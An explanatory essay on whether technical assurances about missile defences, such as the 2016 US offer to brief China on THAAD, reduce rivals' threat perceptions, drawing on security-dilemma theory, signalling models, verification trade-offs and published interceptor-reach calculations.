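# Whether technical assurances about defensive systems reduce rival states' threat perceptions

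## What a technical assurance is, and why defences alarm rivals

A technical assurance is a claim, backed by engineering facts, that a system cannot do what a rival fears. Governments have offered such assurances mostly about missile defences. The builder tells a nuclear-armed rival that its interceptors (missiles or satellite-launched weapons that destroy an attacking missile or its warhead in flight) are too few, too slow or in the wrong place to stop the rival's missiles. The aim is to lower the rival's threat perception, its estimate of how likely and how able another state is to harm it. Whether assurances do this is still disputed after some sixty years of evidence, and the same question now arises over artificial intelligence.

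An exchange in March 2016 illustrates most of the difficulty with technical assurances. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb in January and launched a long-range rocket in February, and the United States and South Korea had begun talks on stationing an American missile defence system, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), in the South. China objected. On 22 March Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told reporters that the United States hoped to discuss the system's "very technical limitations and facts" with China, according to a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2016). A week later Antony Blinken, the deputy secretary of state, explained the same offer to go through the specifications by saying, "We realize China may not believe us," according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2016). The next day Hong Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry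 spokesman, replied that the deployment was "not a simple technical issue, but it is a strategic one", according to The Korea Times' *China snubs US offer of talks on missile shield in S. Korea*.

Some of this may have been stonewalling, but Beijing had not always treated explanation as irrelevant. *Issue Primer No. 1 THAAD* (2016), from the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), records that in February China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said that China should receive a "convincing explanation". Gottemoeller's main technical fact was that THAAD can defend only the territory on which it stands. When a reporter pointed out that China was worried about the radar, she answered that without missiles there was not much difference. Wang had complained about that radar. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Talks about US's Plan to Deploy THAAD Missile Defense System* (2016) quotes him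 as saying that its coverage went far beyond what the Korean Peninsula needed. Chinese strategists feared that it would track their missiles on the way to America as part of a wider network. A fact about THAAD's interceptors, however accurate, did not address that fear.

### How a shield can threaten

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The threat of retaliation deters only if the surviving missiles can reach their targets. No existing defence could stop a full attack by a large arsenal, but an aggressor could destroy most of the victim's missiles on the ground and rely on its defence to intercept the few that survived. *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (Zhao and Stefanovich, 2023), a pair of essays on Chinese and Russian thinking, describes this sequence as China's long-standing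 fear.

Four American systems recur in these disputes. Only the ground-based interceptors, in silos in Alaska and California, were built specifically to protect the American homeland against intercontinental missiles. SM-3 interceptors, based on warships and at land sites in Europe, were designed for regional defence, but the newest version, the SM-3 Block IIA, hit an intercontinental-class target in a test in November 2020. THAAD intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, at altitudes between 40 and 150 kilometres, so it protects a fairly small area. Space-based interceptors would attack missiles from orbit. None is in service yet, but they are part of the Golden Dome programme, which the United States began in 2025.

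Some arithmetic makes the Chinese fear concrete. Let a state have N missiles, of which a fraction s survives a first strike. Its rival has I interceptors, fires k of them at each incoming missile, and destroys each missile that it engages with probability p. The expected number of missiles that get through is

sN − p × min(sN, I/k).

Zhao and Stefanovich count 44 American ground-based interceptors as of October 2022, against more than a hundred Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles and about 72 on submarines. Suppose for illustration that China has 172 missiles, and that the defence fires four interceptors at each missile it engages, with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The defence could then engage 11 missiles and would stop about 10, so about 162 of an untouched Chinese force would arrive. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 per cent of the force, fewer than nine missiles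 would remain. The defence could engage all of them, and on average less than one would arrive.

These numbers favour the defence because they leave out decoys and are based on the assumptions that each missile carries a single warhead, every surviving missile is within reach of the interceptors, and the first strike is more successful than any planner could count on. Still, they show why "44 interceptors cannot stop your arsenal" can be true and fail to reassure a rival, which is concerned about what would be left of its arsenal after a first strike.

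Rivals also worry about what a defensive system could become. According to Zhao and Stefanovich, the mainstream view among Chinese nuclear experts is that the United States could acquire a much more capable defence in future, though some of these experts accept that the present one poses no serious threat. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for the rapid expansion of a limited system beyond its former limits. In *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, Sankaran (2025) argues that Washington has been assembling the parts for breakout, regardless of its stated doctrine. He points to a new naval radar almost a hundred times more sensitive than its predecessor, and to as many as 50 ships that could soon carry missile-defence interceptors.

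Military staffs magnify such prospects through worst-case planning, which means sizing their forces against the most dangerous capability a rival might have, even when a lesser one is more likely. The United States did this in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building defences. Sankaran quotes Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, saying in 1967 that it did not make "much difference what the evidence indicates", because planners had to assume that a limited Soviet system could grow into a capable one. An assurance about a system's present engineering does little to reassure a planner who reasons this way.

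What is at stake is usually called strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. According to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), this idea led Washington to deliberately leave the American homeland open to Russian and Chinese attack, reasoning that a serious defence might provoke those states into an arms race or a first strike in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) distinguishes this narrow sense, about incentives to use nuclear weapons first, from a broader Russian usage that also covers imbalances of conventional forces. Hong Lei told reporters in 2016 that THAAD damaged "regional strategic stability". Engineers could at least address that objection if he meant the narrow sense, but not if he meant the American position in Asia.

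Not everyone accepts that defences and stability conflict. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies once there are three nuclear peers, since any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. On that view, Washington should not want to promise that its defences will leave Russian and Chinese retaliation intact. Some defences also protect a state's ability to retaliate. The Nixon administration approved the Safeguard system in 1969 mainly to shield American missile silos, as *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise* recounts, and a state whose silos are safe has less reason to fire early. Whether a defence alarms rivals therefore depends heavily on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a defensive system or use from an offensive one. A short-range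 interceptor beside a silo field is much easier to identify as defensive than a long-range interceptor on a ship, which can sail anywhere.

### A ladder of assurances

Assurances differ in how much the rival has to take on trust. Signalling theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it is no harder or more expensive for a state with hostile aims than for one with limited aims. A costly signal is an act that is harder or more expensive for the hostile state. The forms below run very roughly from cheap talk to costly signals.

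1. A statement of purpose. The builder says whom the system is for. American policy reviews in 2010, 2019 and 2022 all did so, and said that Washington relied on deterrence, and not on interceptors, against Russia and China. Such statements are easy to undercut. On the day the 2019 review came out, President Trump said that the goal was to destroy any missile launched against the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace", and Zhao and Stefanovich report that Chinese experts often cite remarks of this kind as evidence of the real policy.

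2. A technical briefing, like the one that Washington offered in 2016. The rival can put questions and watch how officials handle them, which Zhao (2016), in *Why China Should Have Dialogues with the U.S. and South Korea*, thought reason enough for Beijing to attend. The builder still chooses what to disclose.

3. A published calculation. Here the rival's own engineers can rerun the work. The key input is often burnout velocity, a missile's speed when its engines stop, which largely fixes what an interceptor can reach. Sankaran did such modelling for Zhao and Stefanovich's volume. With a burnout velocity of 4.5 kilometres per second, an SM-3 Block IIA on a ship off the Chinese coast could not catch a missile climbing from a known Chinese site towards the United States. It might catch one coming down, if the ship lay near an American coast. The result holds for that speed and those sites.

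4. An observed test. A rival can watch flight tests with its national technical means, the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that a state also uses to check treaties. Tests can embarrass an assurance. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official whom Sankaran quotes, recalled that American officials "ridiculed" Russian worries about SM-3s hitting intercontinental missiles, and that the Pentagon then scheduled a test of exactly that. How much the successful test of 2020 proved is arguable. The intercontinental class begins at a range of 5,500 kilometres, while a Chinese missile needs at least 8,000 to reach the United States, and the conditions of the test were probably favourable.

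5. A political declaration. Chinese experts want Washington to acknowledge first of all that the two countries are mutually vulnerable. Washington has held back, partly because some allies fear that the words would weaken the American promise to defend them. That reluctance is what would give the words some value as a signal. A later president could withdraw them.

6. A legal limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences for three decades. The United States left it in 2002.

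7. A verified limit. Verification is checking by one party that another keeps to an agreed limit. Washington said in 2016 that it would run the THAAD radar in a short-range mode; Zhao suggested that Beijing ask for technical measures that would make switching to the long-range mode verifiably harder. The obstacle at this level is the transparency–security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to reassure may also expose what is inspected to attack or copying.

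Strictly, only the briefing, the calculation and the test are technical assurances. A statement of purpose or a political declaration describes what the builder intends, and a limit restricts what the builder may do. The order of the ladder is debatable, since a sceptic could put the political declaration near the bottom. But the ladder suggests a second reading of Hong's reply in 2016. Washington had offered a briefing, and Beijing may have been waiting for a declaration or a limit.

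### What would count as success

An assurance might change what the rival says, what it privately believes, or what it builds. One of these often changes without the others.

Public statements are the easiest sign of threat perception to observe. Judged by them, the 2016 offer failed, since a Chinese spokesperson was still saying a decade later that opposition to THAAD in South Korea had not changed, according to Xinhua's *China's opposition to deployment of US THAAD system in ROK remains unchanged* (2026). But a government may keep protesting after its experts have relaxed, to strain an alliance or win a concession. The speaker's authority also matters. In *Chinese Views on South Korea's Deployment of THAAD*, Swaine separates authoritative Chinese statements from non-authoritative ones, which show a wider range of opinion, and finds that the authoritative statements were fairly subdued before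 the decision to deploy.

Threat perception is a private estimate that outsiders can rarely see, so they guess at motives. ICAS noted in 2016 that Chinese observers who saw no use for THAAD against North Korea inferred that its real target was China, while Americans who did not understand the Chinese objection inferred that China wanted to weaken the alliance. Some American experts still doubt that China is worried at all. Zhao and Stefanovich disagree, arguing that Chinese experts believe what they say about American interceptors, even if they may be mistaken.

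Forces matter most for an arms race, but they change slowly and for many reasons. China has built hundreds of new missile silos, possibly to respond to American defences, to seek great-power status, or to prepare for a larger role for nuclear weapons. Zhao and Stefanovich concede that Beijing has not made a convincing case that it is responding to American defences.

So a briefing could persuade China's missile engineers about the SM-3 while the foreign ministry kept objecting and the country kept building silos. Conversely, a state that had built enough missiles to overwhelm any defence might stop complaining and feel safer without believing the assurance. Anyone who claims that an assurance worked needs to specify the measure and rule out other explanations.

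### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Formal theory can show when a rational rival should believe an assurance, given certain costs and information, but not whether governments reason that way. Engineering calculations are the strongest evidence on whether a given interceptor can reach a given missile, but they cannot establish what the builder will buy next year.

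Archives are the best source for private estimates, because officials wrote the papers in them for their own governments and not to impress a foreign one. But archives open decades late, and far more widely in Washington than in Moscow or Beijing. Case histories show what one side offered, how the other answered and what each did afterwards, but they cannot show what would have happened in 2016 without the briefing offer. Current statements and force building are plentiful but ambiguous in the ways just described.

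Experiments can test whether an assurance causes a change in threat perception by randomly choosing which participants receive it. But the participants are seldom nuclear planners, and nothing they care about is at risk. Treaties involve real weapons and inspectors, but their effect is harder to isolate because states choose which ones to sign, and two rivals willing to accept a verified limit may already have feared each other less.

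The evidence is thinnest for AI, where the question takes two forms. Defensive AI is AI that its owner presents as protective, such as a system that finds software flaws in order to repair them. Monitoring AI is AI proposed for checking compliance with an agreement between states. Official statements and design proposals can show what governments and researchers think would reassure a rival, but they do not yet document a rival changing its forces in response, so much of the argument relies on an analogy with missile defence. The analogy is weakest on whether a rival can tell defensive systems from offensive ones, because satellite images can reveal a silo or a radar but not the purpose of a piece of software.

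## Theory: when a rival should believe an assurance

States that want only safety can still frighten one another into an arms race. No authority can enforce promises between states, so each protects itself, and many of the means that protect one state make others less safe. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this problem, called the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald explained Britain's naval policy to Japan by saying that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may have been sincere, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

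In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security provoke each other into competition. An assurance could help in a spiral, because the rival's fear is mistaken and both sides would gain from correcting it. It ought to fail when the state building the defensive system intends harm. The rival has to decide whether to believe the assurance without knowing which situation it is in.

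### Why missile defence is a hard case

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend (the offence–defence balance) and whether outsiders can tell offensive postures from defensive ones (distinguishability). When defence is easier and the postures are distinguishable, peaceful states buy defensive weapons and aggressors reveal themselves by buying offensive ones. When attack is easier and the postures look alike, even peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Leaders before the First World War believed they were in roughly this situation. Through most of history, defence was easier but the postures looked much the same, so the dilemma was milder. When attack is easier but the postures differ, aggression is still possible, but other states get some warning.

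Distinguishability matters more than defensive advantage. Jervis argues that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures almost abolishes it.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that could protect its cities from retaliation would be free to change the status quo. Jervis concludes that in this setting the offensive weapons are the ones that provide defence. Partly for this reason, some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile silos. Classifying weapons by mobility would not capture this effect. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference proposed that weapons unable to move under their own power could serve only to defend territory, and an interceptor in an Alaskan silo passes that test.

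That distinction fails for a system that covers a whole country, because interceptors bought for a small North Korean attack could also be used against the remnant of a Chinese or Russian force. No feature of the interceptor shows which use its owner intends. The rival can look at the interceptors' numbers and reach, which may change, or try to judge the owner's intentions.

### What words and caps reveal

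Suppose that the builder is one of two types. A limited builder wants protection against a small attack and nothing more. An expansive builder wants eventually to blunt the rival's retaliation. The rival cannot observe the type, and it gives the limited type a probability p. When the builder does something, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where a is the chance that a limited builder would act this way and b is the chance that an expansive builder would.

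Let p be 0.3. A limited builder and an expansive builder would both say that their shield was meant only for North Korea, so a equals b and p′ is still 0.3. In James Fearon's account of why wars happen, states hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. An expansive builder has a strong reason to do so, since a rival that believes the statement will build fewer missiles.

Now suppose that the builder accepts a cap on its interceptors, and that the rival can verify the cap. A limited builder would accept with probability 0.8 and an expansive one with probability 0.1. The rival's estimate of the probability that the builder is limited therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77.

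A more suspicious rival responds much less. If it starts at 0.05, the same cap raises its estimate only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30. To bring this rival to 0.77, the builder would need to accept something that an expansive builder would accept only about one time in eighty. If the builder refused the cap, the rival that began at 0.3 would drop to about 0.09, so raising the subject of a cap can leave a builder worse off than saying nothing.

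The gap between 0.8 and 0.1 comes from the difference in what each type gives up. Suppose calming the rival is worth the same amount to both. A cap separates them when a limited builder loses less than that amount by accepting it and an expansive builder loses more. Both would probably reject a cap of zero, and neither would object to a cap of five thousand. An informative cap has to lie in between, high enough to allow defence against North Korea but too low for defence against China.

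In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) built the best-known model of this kind. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Offensive realists, who belong to a more pessimistic school of international relations theory, hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, contrast this position with the view that a benign state can always find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but not too much to risk.

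*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders whose promises of cooperation cause competing firms to make expensive adjustments, and shows that well-meaning leaders can then reveal their preferences just by announcing them. It is hard to see who would make similar adjustments in response to a government's description of its interceptors.

If the rival's engineers can rerun the calculation behind a technical assurance and confirm its inputs, the claim about the interceptor is more than cheap talk, because a false claim would fail the check. But the check establishes only the system's present capability, which is weak evidence of the builder's type. In its early years, an expansive builder would also own a few dozen interceptors that could not stop a large attack. So a and b are both high, and p barely changes even if the rival accepts every figure in the briefing.

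Even a large change in belief may leave the rival's forces unchanged. Let L be the loss that the rival would suffer if it held back and the builder turned out to be expansive, and let C be the cost of building more missiles. The rival should build whenever

(1 − p)L > C.

If L is ten times C, the rival should keep building until p passes 0.9. The cap raised p from 0.3 to only 0.77, so the rival would be more reassured but would still keep building. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise p to about 0.96, and the rival should then stop.

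A very large L can therefore justify worst-case planning even if the planner doesn't think the builder is probably hostile. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and observes that states trust more easily when they can survive being cheated. On this reasoning, some American analysts argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. In the example, if better-protected missiles cut L to four times C, the threshold falls to 0.75 and the single cap becomes sufficient. In exchange, the builder loses some of its ability to coerce the rival.

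### The commitment problem

The rival's missiles may have to serve for thirty years, and even a true claim about the present system does not bind the builder's later governments. Jervis puts this first among the difficulties of cooperation between states, because leaders cannot commit themselves or their successors to the same path. He applied the point to American plans for limited nuclear strikes in the 1970s. Even if Moscow felt sure that the current American government would not use the new options for expansion, it had no guarantee that later governments would show the same restraint.

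Suppose the cap has raised p to 0.77, and a limited government has a one-in-four chance of being replaced by an expansive one within ten years. If the new government could discard the cap, the chance that the builder is still limited after ten years is about 0.58. That is below even the lower threshold of 0.75, so the rival should go on building, even though it does not dispute anything the present government says.

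A treaty makes reversal more awkward but not impossible, as the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty showed. A long build time protects a rival more dependably. In Jervis's account, a peaceful state can wait if its neighbour would need years to acquire offensive weapons and could not hide the work. Even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will never turn aggressive, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning. If the builder would need eight years to expand its defence and the rival could add enough missiles in four, the rival can postpone deciding whether to add them.

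This suggests that builders often explain the wrong facts. A rival worried about breakout would learn less from burnout velocity than from how many interceptors the factories can make in a year, how many silos are empty, and how long it takes to connect a new radar to the network. Governments rarely volunteer such figures, perhaps because they want to keep their spare capacity.

*Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, argues that the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary. If so, a change of government may make new assurances possible even as it casts doubt on existing ones.

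### The price of letting a rival look

A cap changes a rival's beliefs only if the rival can check it, yet states seldom let each other check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) applies Fearon's puzzle about war to weapons. Arming is expensive, so two rivals ought to prefer an agreement that gives them the same outcome without the expense. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to reach such agreements to the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this failure, because a state could prove its good behaviour by opening its bases and factories.

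In their model one state may arm and the other may monitor it. For an assurance about missile defence, the builder is the state that may arm and the rival is the monitor. The builder keeps an agreement without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in any period with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the builder than being punished. The left side is the reward that the builder would lose. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The builder forfeits its share of S if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

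With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 10, the agreement holds only if the rival has at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting an effort in each period. If G is 5 and the other values are unchanged, 11 per cent is enough. The rival can monitor less closely when there is less to gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman give the example that an agreement allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, since a few hidden weapons matter less. By the same logic, a rival with a large, well-protected arsenal could tolerate looser checks on a defence.

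Where satellites and spies cannot raise τ to the required level, the builder can raise it further by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether the builder was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors at a base also learn where things are, how well they work and how to attack them. Beyond a certain level of access, the rival would do better to exploit this knowledge than to keep the agreement. The rival therefore has a commitment problem too, because it cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn. No agreement is possible when the rival needs more access than the builder can tolerate.

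Iraq is the most striking case that Coe and Vaynman examine. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior Americans concluded that it was hiding weapons. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would reveal how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Cold War negotiators also faced the problem that inspections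 could reveal too much, and they found ways round it in only a few treaties.

The trade-off may be especially awkward for missile defence. The data that would best convince China that an interceptor cannot stop its missiles, such as what the sensor can see and which decoys confuse it, would also help China defeat the interceptor. If the data leaked, they would help North Korea too.

The trade-off also weakens the signal in the Bayesian example. Suppose inspection is so revealing that a limited builder accepts it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, while an expansive builder still accepts with probability 0.1. Acceptance now raises p from 0.3 to only 0.46. Refusal lowers it to 0.28 rather than 0.09, because limited builders usually refuse too. A rival that understood the trade-off would therefore infer little from a refusal, although on Coe and Vaynman's evidence, high officials in Washington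 read a great deal into Iraq's refusal.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Arms control scholars distinguish two properties that matter here. The first is distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Long-range missiles in silos are distinctive and do one job, so they have been comparatively easy to limit. Technologies that are widely used and have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones are the hardest to limit, because they require close inspection, which would dangerously expose other parts of the country's armed forces and economy.

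Spacecraft moved into that category during the 1970s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Some parts of a modern missile defence, such as a silo in Alaska, are easy to identify and fairly isolated, but the defence also depends on satellites, radars and command networks that serve many other purposes. Much AI is likely to be even harder to verify, since similar software can run in a hospital and a missile battery, and the relevant differences may lie in code that owners don't want to show.

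Some critics think this line of argument relies too much on detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American policy institute, argues that hostile governments will not give up capabilities they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The second charge, if true, would seriously weaken the argument, because in Coe and Vaynman's inequality detection deters only when punishment follows, and a rival that overlooks cheating gains nothing from a high τ. The first charge is less of a problem, because if only limited builders will accept a cap, accepting it shows a rival that the builder is limited.

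### Images and selected cues

The theory so far assumes that the rival weighs evidence carefully and consistently. Governments are less consistent than that, and Jervis gives reasons to expect particular errors. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for security. A state already disposed to see another as an enemy also reacts faster and more strongly to whatever that state does.

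This disposition can affect both the starting value of p and how the rival interprets evidence. A rival that starts at 0.05 is hard to move. Suppose also that Chinese planners think the builder is so devious that an expansive America would accept a cap with probability 0.7, expecting to evade it later. The cap that would have raised p from 0.3 to 0.77 then raises it to only 0.33. In this way, a rival can keep a fixed image of its enemy despite a good deal of costly reassurance, without any single step in its reasoning looking unreasonable.

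The state building a system can also misjudge its rival. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A state does not see that its own arms alarm others, so it assumes that anyone who arms in response must have aggressive aims. In 1949, while the Senate was considering the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Officials who think this way will take a rival's objection to a harmless system as confirmation of the rival's bad intentions, and explaining the system better will only make further objections look worse to them.

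People also judge a state's intentions by what its weapons are good for. Neville Chamberlain reasoned in January 1939 that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so it could not want more arms for defence. He was right about Hitler. Chinese observers of THAAD reasoned the same way in 2016. This method is sensible, but it depends on knowing what the other side fears, and Jervis warns that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others. Too much empathy can also mislead. British leaders who blamed the First World War partly on misunderstanding were predisposed to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited.

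On this account, a technical briefing has another problem, because leaders may not rely on engineering detail. A presidential boast like Trump's in 2019 could influence them more than trajectory calculations, particularly if the boast fits what they already believed.

### Real fear and professed fear

The rival may also understand the system's limits perfectly well and complain anyway, to gain bargaining advantage or to justify a military budget at home. In that case a better assurance is pointless, because the rival never held the belief that the assurance is meant to correct.

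The theory of cheap talk gives this suspicion some support. A rival will protest if it is alarmed, but also if it is not alarmed and expects to gain by protesting, so the builder learns as little from a protest as the rival learns from a statement of purpose. A reassured rival also has reason to keep quiet about it. Jervis notes that when a state stresses how much it gains from cooperation, it invites the other side to demand a larger share. Similarly, a government that admitted to feeling safe would lose bargaining leverage.

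Governments have sometimes used arms control for other ends. An article in War on the Rocks describes President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let the superpowers inspect each other from the air. The United States stood to gain valuable intelligence if Moscow accepted and a propaganda victory if it refused. *Deflective Cooperation* (2023), on Cold War talks about conventional weapons, observes that states may create "empty" or "decoy" arrangements to hide failed negotiations. These cases show that public positions on arms can be insincere, but they don't establish that Russian or Chinese complaints about missile defence are insincere.

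In other cases, the builder's own experts conceded that a rival's objection had merit. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan objected to an American proposal to limit its heavy cruisers to 60 per cent of the American number. It wanted 70 per cent and said the difference would make an attack possible. According to Jervis, American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

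The two hypotheses lead to different expectations, although few of them are decisive.

| Evidence | If the fear is real | If the fear is professed |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | Officials give their own leaders much the same warnings that they give foreigners | Officials privately rate the system as weak, or discuss how to exploit the issue |
| Response to a sound calculation | Objections to present capability fade, and worries about expansion remain | Objections continue regardless of the answers |
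| Response to a checkable cap | The rival negotiates over terms and offers something in return | The rival avoids an agreement that would end a useful grievance |
| Timing of protests | Protests follow changes in the defence | Protests follow elections, alliance disputes and other negotiations |
| Military spending | The rival pays for ways to evade or overwhelm the defence, and eases off if the defence shrinks | Spending follows other plans |

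The psychological account leads to most of the same expectations as real fear, but not about the cap. A rival with a fixed image of the builder would suspect a trick even if the terms were generous, and to outsiders its reluctance would look much like that of a government that wants to keep its grievance. Private papers are the best way to tell the two apart, because an official who really suspects a trick will tell colleagues so.

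A state's spending on countermeasures is better evidence of alarm than its statements, because a state that feels no alarm has less reason to buy expensive missiles, though it may buy them for other reasons. Some parts of a government can also be alarmed while others are protecting a grievance. China's refusal of the THAAD briefing in 2016 fits either explanation. A government protecting a grievance would have refused, and a frightened one might have too if it expected to hear only about the interceptors' present range.

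## Engineering calculations: what they settle and what they leave open

Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, it coasts, and gravity almost entirely determines its path until it re-enters the atmosphere. An interceptor also coasts, apart from small corrections near the end. Anyone who knows where and when each one launched and how fast it was going can calculate whether the two could meet. Engineers call an interceptor's ability to meet its target "kinematic reach", which is necessary for a hit but does not guarantee one.

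The most closely studied case is the system the Obama administration announced in 2009 to protect Europe against Iranian missiles. The plan put SM-3 interceptors on ships and at two land sites, Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland. Russian officials objected that some of these interceptors could stop Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on their way to the United States. Russian and American engineers could check this claim with the same equations because it was about the interceptors' reach.

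### From launch point to intercept

In *The United States’ European Phased Adaptive Approach Missile Defense System*, a RAND Corporation study, Sankaran (2015) did the calculation in roughly these steps.

1. Choose the missile's launch site and target, and assume a trajectory. The usual choice is the minimum-energy trajectory, which needs the least speed to cover the distance. This fixes the missile's position at every second of its flight.
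2. Choose the interceptor's launch site.
3. Choose a delay. The defence has to detect the launch and track the missile before it knows where to aim.
4. For each later point on the missile's path, find the speed at which the interceptor would have to leave in order to arrive on time. This is Lambert's problem, a standard piece of orbital mechanics: given two positions and a flight time, find the launch velocity.
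5. Take the lowest of those speeds and compare it with the interceptor's burnout velocity.

The main published example comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The joint committees found that an interceptor at Redzikowo would need a burnout velocity above 5.5 kilometres per second to reach a Russian ICBM flying to Washington from Vypolzovo, a base north-west of Moscow. Analysts usually assume 4.5 kilometres per second for the SM-3 Block IIA, the fastest version of the missile.

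A rough calculation shows why an interceptor speed of 4.5 kilometres per second is too slow. Like Sankaran's, it assumes that both the missile and the interceptor reach full speed at launch, that there is no air resistance and that the Earth does not rotate. Under these assumptions, the missile leaves Vypolzovo at about 6.7 kilometres per second and covers the 7,500 kilometres to Washington in about 27 minutes. The table shows the missile's flight past Redzikowo if the interceptor launches at the same instant.

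| Time since the ICBM's launch | ICBM's altitude | Distance from Redzikowo over the ground | Time a 4.5 km/s interceptor needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min 4 s | 360 km | 850 km | 3 min 57 s |
| 4 min 12 s | 660 km | 1,060 km | 6 min 18 s |
| 6 min 10 s | 880 km | 1,470 km | Cannot get there |

The first row shows the missile's closest approach, where the interceptor arrives nearly two minutes late. After about five and a half minutes, the missile is too high and too far away for a 4.5 km/s interceptor to reach. On these assumptions, the interceptor needs a speed of at least about 5.8 km/s, which agrees with the committees' threshold. If it leaves 155 seconds after the missile, it needs about 6.5 km/s.

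The Romanian case is simpler. An SM-3 Block IB with an assumed burnout velocity of 3.5 kilometres per second can travel at most about 1,400 kilometres over the ground. Vypolzovo is nearly 1,700 kilometres from Deveselu, and a missile launched from there towards Washington would move further away. The joint committees did not publish a Romanian version of their example, but Sankaran found that even the faster Block IIA, fired from Deveselu with no delay, could not reach an ICBM launched from any Russian site.

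### How far to trust the result

The National Academy of Sciences and its Russian partners concluded that planned American regional defences would have a "negligible effect" on Russia's ability to retaliate. Their calculation covered only ICBMs in fixed silos, not Russia's submarines or mobile launchers. They assumed accurate tracking and no countermeasures (decoys and other devices that mislead a defence). They did not estimate whether an interceptor that reached a missile would hit or destroy it.

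The calculation leaves out countermeasures and assumes perfect tracking. Both simplifications favour the defence, and the interceptor still cannot reach the missile, which makes the conclusion stronger. Leaving out decoys would matter much more if the interceptor could reach the missile, because the analyst would then need to know how often it hit, and that depends on the decoys.

One simplification in the model favours the Russian missile by ignoring the time it takes to accelerate. A real ICBM takes about three minutes to reach full speed, so it would lag behind the missile in the model. The interceptor also gets a head start, but a smaller one because its engines burn for less time. On balance, the model probably gives the ICBM an advantage of about a minute that it would not have in practice.

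A one-minute difference in launch delay changes little for the site in Poland. Sankaran's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* reports that a delay of more than 45 seconds would put Russian ICBMs out of that site's reach, even for an interceptor travelling at 5.5 kilometres per second. Real delays are much longer. Early-warning satellites need nearly 30 seconds to see an ICBM, because it has to climb above any cloud, and tracking radars then have to pick it up. Some Russian experts claimed that an American-linked radar at Vardø in Norway could do so 140 seconds after launch. Sankaran accepted their figure, although a later one would have helped his case, and added 15 seconds to compute an intercept point and fire, for a total delay of 155 seconds.

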